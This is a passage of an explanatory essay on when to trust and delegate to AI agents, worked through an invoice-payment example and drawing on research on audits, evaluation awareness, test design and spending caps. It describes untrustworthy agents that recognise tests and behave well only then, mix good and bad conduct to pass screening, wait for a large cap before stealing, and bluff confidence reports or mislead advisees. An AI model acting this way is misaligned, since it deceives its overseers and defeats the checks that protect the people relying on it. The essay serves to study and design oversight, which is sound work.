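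On the other hand, a planted fault may barely be present. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench and found that only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. If a model lacks the behaviour, failing to find it would still count as a miss, which makes the catch rate look too low. The main AuditBench results, however, come from the larger models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

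Kane and colleagues also tested their method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. The researchers train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and see how readily the model adopts it, since a model that already has the behaviour should need less training. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen made false claims about running code at 64% of the level it reached with full training. For two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

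This is encouraging evidence from natural faults, but Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method misses a fault or raises a false alarm. An auditor also needs examples of the suspected behaviour and permission to train the model, which a firm renting an invoice agent may not have. Other researchers had already discovered both behaviours. Any catch rate for natural faults excludes those nobody has found, which are probably the hardest to detect.

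### Stronger auditors and stronger targets

A more capable auditor would probably find more of the faults in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help to use their tools well. But the models under audit are improving too, and a capable one might recognise an audit and behave well during it. None of these experiments measures whether auditors or the models they audit are improving faster. Prasanna and colleagues point out that no existing model organism reliably and strategically evades audits, so current catch rates come from models that are easier to catch than the ones that worry researchers most.

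Developers already have to judge their strongest models without such a measurement. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. In an analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author agrees with the conclusion, but mostly because of what he already believed about the model. He considers much of the evidence for the assessment's reliability weak. If the director could not establish an audit's catch rate, her confidence after a pass would likewise depend mainly on what she believed beforehand.

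Auditors may be able to uncover a model's hidden behaviour by auditing a second model trained on its answers. Prasanna and colleagues trained ordinary Llama "students" on the everyday answers of AuditBench models, hoping that the students would pick up the hidden behaviour without becoming as good at hiding it. Using only three answers, given under the strict instructions, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials with the students and 38% with the original models. With 50 answers, however, it described the behaviour exactly in 49% of trials with the students and 62% with the originals. Students also revealed much less when they were built on a different base model, or when the original had received the stronger training against confession.

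### Faults in the test itself

An audit can also go wrong because the test is faulty. A task may have a wrong answer key, or instructions that leave out something the agent needs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI models to find such faults. On BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology, five models together found 20 of 24 known issues (83.3%), while the best single model found 54.2%. If all five had been as good as the best and had made their mistakes independently, they would have found about 98%. They found fewer partly because they tended to miss the same issues.

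They also produced 272 findings that matched none of the known issues. The researchers reviewed these and judged only 24 to be strong possible inconsistencies, which fell into five distinct clusters of tasks. Checking all 50 tasks cost less than $15, so the main burden is the time people spend sorting real faults from false alarms.

Correcting errors in a test can raise or lower an agent's score. The director's agent failed one of 80 trial payments. If that failure came from a wrong answer key, the agent made no mistakes, and its expected failure rate falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, using the uniform prior. If the failure was real and one of the passes should also have been a failure, the agent made two mistakes, and the expected rate rises to 3.7%. She should therefore have someone check a sample of the passes as well as the failure.

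The tools that evaluators use to read agents' records can make mistakes too. In introducing their 2026 paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that these tools also need to be evaluated. They cite the investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators in that investigation relied on other agents to find harmful actions and acknowledged that this approach had limitations and biases.

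The director can test her own auditor on a small scale. Suppose she adds 50 bad payments to a copy of the agent's log, and the auditor finds 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%, all above her break-even rate. She can estimate the false-alarm rate from payments already confirmed to be good. The catch rate applies only to the kinds of bad payment she added, so she should copy them from real frauds and errors where she can.

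## What if the agent behaves differently when tested?

A catch rate means little if an untrustworthy agent behaves well only during the audit. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 involved some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these cars to an AI agent that hides its intentions in simulated tests so that people will give it real work.

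Suppose the director's invoice agent, if untrustworthy, always recognises the audit and behaves as a trustworthy agent would. Either kind of agent then fails only through false alarms, 5% of the time. If 80 of 100 agents are trustworthy, 76 of those and 19 of the other 20 would pass. After a pass, the probability that her agent is trustworthy is therefore 76/95, or 80%, the same as before the audit. A second audit or 300 clean trial payments would also add nothing if the agent recognised them as tests.

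If an untrustworthy agent recognises this audit with probability s, the catch rate falls from 80% to 80% − 75% × s. At s = 30%, the catch rate is already below the director's break-even rate of 57.8%, so she should pay nothing for the audit.

### Tests that look like the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can hide from the agent which tasks are real. She can't restrict or punish the agent, but she can run N tests that look exactly like the real task and announce beforehand which test results will lead her to delegate. The agent knows these rules, but it doesn't remember earlier tasks and can't tell whether the present one is a test. The principal can arrange this by resetting the agent to the same starting state before each task, or by running identical copies of it.

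Every task looks the same to the agent, so it can only choose one probability w of behaving well in both the tests and the real task. A trustworthy agent always behaves well. An untrustworthy one gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets zero if the principal does not delegate. The loss of 1 reflects a deliberate worst-case assumption that the untrustworthy agent would rather do nothing than do the work properly.

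If the principal delegates only after N good tests, the untrustworthy agent's expected gain is

w^N × [R(1 − w) − w].

An agent that always misbehaves never gets the work, and one that always behaves well gets the work and loses by it. The best choice lies in between:

w = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1, the agent behaves well 25% of the time if there is one test and 45% of the time if there are ten. It behaves better with more tests because any given task is more likely to be a test. But it also has more tests to pass, and its chance of passing all ten is only about 0.04%. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. They also describe a disciplining effect, where an untrustworthy agent that gets the work will sometimes do it properly.

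Whether the director should screen or discipline depends on R. An untrustworthy agent will never behave well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because beyond that it would lose on average by getting the work. The director needs good conduct at least 90% of the time. If R is below 9, no untrustworthy agent will behave well that often, so she should screen. With enough tests, her expected value approaches 8, the same as with a perfect audit.

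If R is 19, the agent will tolerate behaving well up to 95% of the time. The director can then announce that she will delegate to any agent that behaves well in at least, say, 94.9% of a very long series of tests. An untrustworthy agent will behave well just over 94.9% of the time, both in the tests and in the real task, and will almost always get the work. Her expected value approaches 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90) = 9. This is better than a perfect audit, because she gets useful work from both kinds of agent.

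### A simplified version

In a simplified version of the model, the untrustworthy agent neither gains nor loses by behaving well, and the tests always detect misconduct. The director delegates one real task if the agent passes all n tests. The agent profits only if it passes them all and then misbehaves on the real task. If it misbehaves with probability m on each test and on the real task, the chance of this is (1 − m)^n × m, which is highest at m = 1/(n + 1).

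| Tests | Misbehaves each time | Passes every test | Passes, then misbehaves in real use | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 10.5% | 6.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 3.9% | 8.0 |
| 19 | 5% | 38% | 1.9% | 8.4 |

With nine tests, an untrustworthy agent that gets the work does it properly nine times in ten. That is the director's threshold for delegating, so on average she loses nothing by delegating to it. More tests hardly improve the screening, and at least 37% of untrustworthy agents pass however many she runs. Nearly all the further benefit comes from discipline, meaning that untrustworthy agents misbehave less often. If each test caught misconduct only 80% of the time, an untrustworthy agent would misbehave more often. With nine tests, it would pass and then misbehave 4.8% of the time.

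Now suppose good conduct in real use earns the agent b, perhaps because it cares a little about the firm, while misconduct earns it B. If an agent that always behaves well starts to misbehave with a small probability m, it gains m(B − b) in real use and loses about nmb by failing tests. It therefore behaves well throughout once nb is at least B − b, or

n + 1 ≥ B/b.

If misconduct is worth 20 times as much to the agent as good conduct, 19 tests are enough. The director would then gain 10 from either kind of agent, without finding out which kind she has.

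### Keeping to the announced rule

So far the director has kept to the rule she announced, even when she would do better to break it. With 19 tests in the simplified version, an agent that fails one has shown it is untrustworthy, but it still behaves well 95% of the time, so she would gain by giving it the work anyway. If the agent expects this, it has no reason to behave well.

Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can't commit to a rule never gets more than she would from perfect screening, which is 8 in the director's case. She can still get that much. In their own model with R = 19, if she delegates only after 18 good tests, the untrustworthy agent behaves well exactly 90% of the time. Delegating to an agent that has failed a test is worth zero to her, so she has no reason to break the rule.

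An agent that remembers earlier tasks is harder to test, because it can count them. The director could draw the number of tests at random from 0 to 99, with each number equally likely. An untrustworthy agent would then do best to misbehave on the first task, and she would catch it 99% of the time. But one draw in 100 requires her to delegate without any test, and with 80% confidence in the agent she would refuse. More generally, there is always some point at which an untrustworthy agent is sure to misbehave if she delegates, and a principal who can't commit in advance won't delegate there. Chen and colleagues show that her tests are then no use, and she can only decide on her prior.

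*Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, an undated forum post, argues that a record of past tasks would help an agent work out whether it is being trained, tested or used for real work. If the director wants an invoice agent that remembers each supplier's habits, she should test copies that start with the same memories and keep nothing from the tests.

### When the agent has clues

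Perfect disguise is a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues show that a principal who can commit can still screen almost perfectly, given enough tests, if every clue the agent might see at work also appears in the tests with some minimum probability. The agent must misbehave after at least one of these clues, or it would gain nothing from getting the work. That clue keeps appearing in the tests, so the principal eventually catches the agent.

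The director may need many more tests, though, if the agent can tell some of them from real work. In the simplified version, suppose every real supplier has a working website, but only one test supplier in ten does. An untrustworthy agent can behave well whenever the website is missing. With nine tests, its chance of passing and then misbehaving rises from 3.9% to 39%, and the director would need about 95 tests to bring it back to 3.9%. If no test supplier has a website, the agent always passes and always misbehaves at work. She should therefore spend her money on a few tests that the agent can't tell from real work rather than on many it can recognize.

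Some agents may sometimes learn for certain that a task is real and not a test. In the paper's model, screening still works if the chance of this is below 1/(R + 1), which is 50% when R = 1. Above that, it is worthwhile for the agent to behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it is certain. This strategy is always worthwhile for an agent that loses nothing by behaving well.

The method also needs tasks that the principal can simulate without real consequences and whose results she can judge. Invoices suit it fairly well, since she can replay old ones whose outcome she knows. Work that takes months of planning is much harder to simulate or judge.

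The model also assumes that the agent finds its best strategy. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this is computationally hard in general for decision makers that forget, and in their experiments a commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems. A real agent may therefore misjudge how often it can safely misbehave, which could make it easier to catch or more reckless on real tasks.

### Checks and penalties

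The director could also check real payments and penalise misconduct. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Let g be the agent's gain from misconduct that nobody notices, d the catch rate of a check, and F the penalty. If she checks a share h of payments, the agent's expected gain from misbehaving is (1 − hd)g − hdF. This is zero or less when

h ≥ g / [d(g + F)].

With a gain of 10, a catch rate of 80% and a penalty of 90, she must check at least 12.5% of payments. With a penalty of 10 she must check 62.5%, and with a penalty of 2.5 she must check all of them. With no penalty, an agent she catches is no worse off than one that behaved well, so only perfect checks on every payment would leave it with nothing to gain.

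Deterrence raises the commitment problem again. If a check costs the director 1 and has an 80% chance of preventing a loss of 90, it pays for itself only if the agent misbehaves on at least 1.4% of payments. A director who believes her checks have stopped all misconduct will therefore want to stop checking, and the agent can then resume it. Unless she binds herself to a schedule of checks, she should expect some misconduct to continue.

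It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI. The vendor pays any fine, and threats in a prompt made little difference in experiments by Meincke and colleagues. Withdrawing the agent from use penalizes it only if it wants something from future work, and is a weak deterrent if the agent needs only one chance to divert a large sum. Chen and colleagues add that withdrawal may deter an agent less if it expects a successor with similar aims to get the work later. Retraining might deter an agent that wants to keep its present aims, but the vendor decides whether to retrain it.

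I would therefore not rely on deterrence without evidence that the particular agent responds to the penalty. Checks are still useful if it doesn't, because they can stop bad payments.

### Can current models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of tests and of real use and asking which were which. The full set had 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

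Small differences between models' scores mean little here, because the same questions don't work equally well on every model, and using a fixed set can understate a model's score by up to 0.08. The model that produced a record also accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the records of real use seemed.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being prompted, assuming that the models answer honestly. Every model mistook some tests for real use or some real use for tests. That is a little reassuring for a director who relies on disguised tests, although an agent inside her firm might have better clues than these transcripts contain.

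Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of its runs in some tests. The developer's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives rates of 20% early in training and 80% later. More encouragingly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer model, mentioned being in a test about as often in safety tests as on prompts from real use, except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards.

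But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six open models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to detect better than chance whether it was being tested. In the one family with public versions from each stage of training, the signal was present before the model learned to follow instructions. So the fact that a model like Beam rarely mentions tests is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed them.

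The director needs to know whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in September 2025, when they tested training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises such results as showing that models can take fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentions the test, and more when researchers remove that reasoning. Some of the models' good conduct was therefore a response to being tested.

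This doesn't show that a model plans to deceive anyone. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models instead play the part they think a researcher expects. When the prompt told models that they were dealing with real users, they still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised their estimates by a further 13% to 27%. A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Whatever the reason, the director's decision depends on how much the model's behavior in the test differs from its behavior at work, which a recognition score doesn't measure.

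### Tests made from real work

One remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In these tests, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

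The replies also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Another method used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour both methods covered, the first was right 92% of the time and the second 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the simulated and the real environment.

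The director could test her agent on last year's invoices in the same way. She would have to simulate the bank and the suppliers' replies convincingly, and Williams and colleagues found simulating tools realistically the hardest part. Replaying a single step also won't expose an agent that behaves well while the stakes are low and waits for a larger sum before misbehaving.

### Agents that report their own confidence

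An agent can also influence the director's decision by what it says about its work. Suppose it labels each invoice "confident" or "unsure", and she delegates the ones labeled "confident". In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user can instead do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

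In the two-round version of this game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, a pattern that neither side would gain by departing from. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff. In theory, an agent might also understate its confidence to avoid a task on which it could be seen to fail, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

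The researchers put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. Because the model didn't have to estimate its own ability, any false report was a response to the game. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

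The model then answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chances. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the answers right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, its accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% within it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed these reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing how the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off without them unless at least 64% were the more able kind. The user in these calculations is a formula and the game is short, so the 68% is only a rough guide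 to what a real firm would lose.

The director can apply her own test to such a report. Suppose the agent handles every easy invoice correctly and every hard one wrongly, and that 80% of her invoices are easy. The agent is 98.3/56, or about 1.8, times as likely to report confidence on an easy invoice as on a hard one. She should delegate only if this ratio is above 2.25, so she should keep the invoice even when the agent says it is confident.

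## Can the principal delegate only part of the work?

So far the director has mostly tried to learn more about the agent. She can also limit the harm it could do. If she is 95% confident in the agent and gains 10 when it is trustworthy, delegating has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × L, where L is the loss from an untrustworthy agent. This is above zero as long as L is below 190. Rearranging the delegation threshold gives the general limit on the loss:

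L < G × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the agent is trustworthy, so the highest acceptable loss is the gain multiplied by the odds. At 80% confidence the odds are 4 to 1, and the director can accept a loss of up to 40.

### A cap in place of an audit

Before the audit, the director is 80% confident in the agent, and the possible loss of 90 is too large for her to delegate. Suppose a cap on what the agent can spend cuts the loss to 20 and leaves the gain at 10. Delegating without an audit is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as the audit was worth without the cap. If she uses both the cap and the audit, and delegates only after a pass, the expected value is 0.76 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 6.8. Adding either measure to the other raises the value by only 2.8, because both reduce her losses from the same untrustworthy agents.

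A cap usually reduces her gain. Caps work well for invoices, because a small bill takes about as much of the clerk's time as a large one, while the possible loss grows with the sum. Suppose 90% of the firm's bills are below 1,000 and make up 20% of the money. If the agent may pay only those, the gain falls to 9 and the loss to 18, and delegating is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 18 = 3.6. Handing over a random tenth of all bills would not help, because it would cut the gain and the loss in the same proportion and leave the threshold at 90%.

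The director needs to cap the total the agent can spend before someone would notice a problem, because an agent with a limit of 1,000 per payment can still lose 100,000 in 100 payments. The payment system should enforce this cap, since an untrustworthy agent may ignore an instruction. If the agent passes part of the task to other agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose that it hand on only the permissions needed for that part. These helpers also need to share one cap, because ten helpers with separate limits of 1,000 can lose 10,000 between them.

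### Limiting what the AI can see

A principal who takes an AI's advice but makes the decisions herself can limit the harm by choosing what information the AI sees. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang study a designer who decides which patient attributes to show an AI before it advises her on whom to treat. The AI either shares her aims or wants the opposite, and she doesn't know which. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets zero for each she leaves untreated.

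Suppose the principal knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Without the AI she treats nobody, since treating everyone would do more harm than good. She shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have and 60% lack, without knowing how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and she treats any group where the reported share is at least half. Her only check on these reports is that together they must imply that 40% of all patients need treatment.

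In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. She treats them, and her average payoff over all patients is 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute still identifies exactly those who need treatment, but the AI reports that none of the 40% with the attribute need it and that two-thirds of the 60% without the attribute do. The report agrees with her records because it implies that 40% of all patients need treatment (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). She treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need treatment, and her average payoff is −0.6.

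She could choose an attribute that singles out fewer patients:

| Share of patients singled out | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| None (distrust point) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Just under 20% (hedge point) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40% (trust point) | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The worst case drops sharply when the attribute singles out 20% of patients. To get a group treated, the AI must claim that at least half of it needs treatment. Only 40% of all patients do, so the AI can never get more than 80% of all patients treated. If the attribute singles out fewer than 20%, the other group is too large for the AI to claim believably that half of it needs treatment. If the attribute singles out 30%, a hostile AI can get the other 70% treated. At least 10 of those 70 percentage points must be patients who need treatment, so the worst case is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5.

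The efficient frontier is the set of worst-case and best-case pairs where she can't improve one without worsening the other. In this example it consists of two straight lines, one from the distrust point to the hedge point and one from the hedge point to the trust point. The 30% attribute lies below the frontier. If she tossed a coin between the hedge and trust points, she would get the same best case of 0.3 on average, with a worst case of only −0.4.

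The principal's choice depends on α, the weight she gives to the worst case. This weight could be her probability that the AI is misaligned. The trust point is worth 0.4 − α to her, the hedge point 0.2 − 0.4α, and the distrust point zero. She should choose the trust point if α is below one-third, the hedge point if it is between one-third and one-half, and the distrust point if it is above one-half.

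The last cutoff is 50% because a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did nine times as much harm, as in the director's case, the designer would treat only groups with a reported need of at least 90%, so the AI could no longer pass off the 60% group as needing treatment. But she would risk losing nine points for each point she could gain at best, so she should use the AI only if she is more than 90% confident in it, which is the same delegation threshold as before.

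### Rare groups and gradual withdrawal

The trade-off is simpler when fewer than a third of patients need treatment. If an attribute singles out a share q of patients, and q is no higher than the share who need treatment, the best case is q and the worst case is −q. Suppose 30% need treatment and the designer will accept wrongly treating at most 10% of all patients. Fudenberg and Liang advise her to choose an attribute that singles out no more than 10%, either as one group or as several smaller ones. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45% of all patients need treatment, and she knows that only 30% do. A rare attribute protects her by limiting how many decisions the AI can change, even though she can't check what it says about any of them.

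The designer may already know that need differs between groups of patients. Fudenberg and Liang describe a hospital that decides who should have a cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. It knows from past data that 65% of patients in one group need it, and 52% in another. Without an AI it would treat everyone in both groups. Their formulas give these payoffs, with the worst case first:

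| Share needing treatment | Trust point | Hedge point | Distrust point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.35, 0.65 | 0, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| 52% | −0.48, 0.52 | 0, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.04 |

In the 65% group, moving from the trust point to the hedge point improves the worst case by 0.35 and worsens the best case by only 0.05. In the 52% group, the same move improves the worst case by 0.48 but worsens the best case by 0.44. As its pessimism α grows, the hospital should therefore start hedging in the 65% group once α passes 12.5%, but in the 52% group only once α passes about 48%. Hedging lets the AI affect at most 30% of patients in the first group and 4% in the second. Once α reaches 50%, the hospital should stop using the AI for every group. Groups in which fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment have no useful hedge point, so there the hospital should go straight from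 trust to distrust when α reaches 50%.

### How far the model's assumptions hold

The misaligned AI in this model is deliberately extreme. It knows exactly how the attribute relates to the need for treatment and reports whatever does the most harm. A less hostile or less informed AI can do no more harm under the same restrictions, so the worst-case figures still hold as limits. But a designer who plans for a fully hostile AI may give up too much if the real one merely favours its vendor's products. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They also note that part of their proof, which shows that an attribute with two values is always enough, fails if the AI might be only partly aligned.

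The best case assumes that the attribute is very useful, which the designer may doubt. In an extension, she gives a weight β to the possibility that the attribute relates to the need for treatment in the least favourable way, so that an honest AI finds nothing useful in it but a hostile one can still mislead her. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the result implies that she should use the AI only if α + β is below 1. A designer who sets β at 80% would need to be more than 80% confident in the AI, even though right and wrong treatments have equal stakes.

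Other knowledge can make her more willing to use the AI. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and she can find an attribute that never lowers anyone's chance of needing it below 24%. If she singles out about 8% of patients, the best case is 0.08 and the worst is only about −0.04, because some of the wrongly chosen patients will need treatment anyway. She can then gain from using the AI even when α is 60%.

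The check against known averages works only if those averages are right. If the true share needing treatment has fallen from 40% to 20%, a hostile AI can still make false claims that agree with the old records, and the check would reject an honest AI's report. The limit for a rare group holds whatever the true average is, because a designer who treats only the 10% she singled out can't wrongly treat more than 10%.

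The designer must also control everything the AI sees and make the final decision herself. An invoice agent that can read the firm's email will learn far more than she chose to show it, and an agent that makes payments directly doesn't have to produce a believable report first. For such an agent, she needs a fixed limit on how many payments it can decide on.

### Starting small

The director could begin with a low cap and raise it as the agent builds a clean record. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that do this with a new partner in a less developed country. The firms place a trial order or run a pilot project to learn whether the partner can carry out a large one.

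This works if the agent behaves in the same way whatever the stakes, as it might if the worry is its competence. Suppose a trustworthy agent always has a clean month, and an untrustworthy one has a clean month half the time. Each clean month then doubles the odds that the agent is trustworthy. It also doubles the highest average monthly loss from an untrustworthy agent that the director should accept:

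| Clean months | Odds | Confidence | Highest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 80 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 160 |
| 3 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 320 |

Now suppose an untrustworthy agent behaves perfectly until it can take at least 200. While the stakes stay below that, its record will be as clean as a trustworthy agent's, so the odds remain 4 to 1 however many clean months the principal sees, and the highest loss she should accept remains 40. If she followed the table and risked a loss of 300 after three clean months, she would expect a small gain, but the true expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 300 = −52.

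*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work, but in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

How fast the director raises the cap can affect when an untrustworthy agent steals. Suppose the agent gains nothing from honest work, can steal the full cap once, and values a gain next month at 90% of the same gain now. It will wait if next month's cap is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the present one. If the cap doubles every month, the agent waits until the cap stops rising and then steals the largest possible sum. If the cap rises by 10% a month, the agent does better by stealing in the first month, when the director has the least to lose. The drawback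 is that a cap rising this slowly takes about two years to grow ninefold.

The director can't rely on the agent being this impatient. An AI agent that cares equally about gains at any date would wait under any rising cap. A 10% chance each month that the vendor will replace it would give it a reason to hurry, unless it expects its successor to share its goals.

Starting small also works less well if the parties can revise the plan. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes together, and can each cooperate or betray. A strict condition on renegotiation selects a single equilibrium, in which they start small. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) examines the most efficient equilibria of such a partnership. The stakes also grow over time in these equilibria, but good and bad types separate quickly, unlike under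 renegotiation. Good types can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start.

The director has a similar reason to keep to her schedule. After several clean months on a slow schedule, she will have good reason to trust the agent, so she will want to raise the cap faster. But if an untrustworthy agent expects her to do so, it will behave well until she does, and the clean months will no longer be good evidence. The comparison with Watson's partners is loose, because the agent doesn't have to worry that the director will betray it.

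The principal can get some evidence of how the agent acts when the stakes are high without risking large losses. For example, she could include a few large invoices from the start and have the bank hold those payments without the agent's knowledge. If she can't disguise such a test, it is safest to keep the cap at a level that her confidence justified before the agent's clean record began.

### Matching authority to the task

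Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on several of these ideas in a practical scheme that would set an agent's authority, and how closely the principal monitors it, by the features of each task. Two of the most important features are reversibility, meaning how far the principal can undo the result, and verifiability, meaning how easily she can check it. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, but open-ended research is hard to verify and so needs either a highly trusted agent or laborious oversight.

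For routine, reversible tasks, an agent could have standing permission to act. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, in some cases after a person approves. If something goes wrong in a reversible task, the system can automatically give the work to another agent. If it goes wrong in an irreversible and critical one, the system should stop or call a person. The invoice director might apply the scheme like this:

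| Task | Can she undo it? | Can she check it easily? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Yes | Yes | Standing permission |
| Schedule next week's payments | Yes, until they settle | Yes | Acts alone under a total cap |
| Pay a new supplier at once | No | Yes | Access for one payment, after the clerk approves |
| Negotiate a two-year contract | No | No | The director keeps the work |

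When a task is too hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing it until someone can check the result of each part. The director could keep the contract negotiation but let the agent compare the prices in three offers. However, every part can be correct while the whole is still a bad deal. Dividing and checking the work also takes effort, and they accept that the full procedure may take more effort than a short, low-stakes and predictable task is worth.

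The scheme is a proposal, without experiments or numerical cutoffs, but the director can calculate the cutoffs from her own gains and losses. For example, if she can reverse two-thirds of the damage from a bad payment, her loss falls from 90 to 30 and her threshold falls from 90% to 75%.

The weakest part of Tomašev and colleagues' proposal is "graduated authority", which places spending caps and compulsory oversight on new agents and lets agents with a strong reputation work with little interference. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for different kinds of work, and judging how an agent works as well as its results. These measures would expose an agent that is good only at easy tasks, but not one that does every small task well and waits to misbehave on a large one,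 unless the credentials cover work with stakes that high. The proposed "circuit breakers", which cancel an agent's access when its reputation suddenly drops, would also act too late if the agent's first bad payment is its largest.

The scheme also includes protections that don't depend on reputation. Tomašev and colleagues argue that some tasks, including financial transactions, should have checks that nobody can skip to save time or money. The director could apply such checks to every payment above a fixed sum, even after years without a mistake.

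## How much should the principal check after delegating?

Requiring a check on every payment is worth the cost only if the agent fails often enough. Suppose the clerk can look over each payment the invoice agent prepares before the bank releases it. This check is quicker than his full approval, costs 2 in his time, and catches 70% of failures. It raises no false alarms, and a failure he catches is worth zero.

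If the agent fails on a share f of its tasks, the expected value per task is 10 − 100f without checks. With checks, it is

10(1 − f) − 0.3 × 90f − 2 = 8 − 37f.

A check on a failing payment saves 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average, so checking pays when 63f is more than 2. Delegating with checks is better than keeping the work when 37f is less than 8. The director's choice therefore falls into three ranges:

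| Failure rate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 3.2% | Delegate without checks |
| 3.2% to 21.6% | Delegate and check |
| Above 21.6% | Keep the work |

At a failure rate of 12%, she would lose 2 per task by delegating without checks and gain about 3.6 by delegating with them. Delegating without checks stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of 10%, so between 10% and 21.6% she gains from delegating only if she checks.

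The middle range is wider when the check is better:

| Catch rate of the check | Start checking above | Keep the work above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4% | 11.0% |
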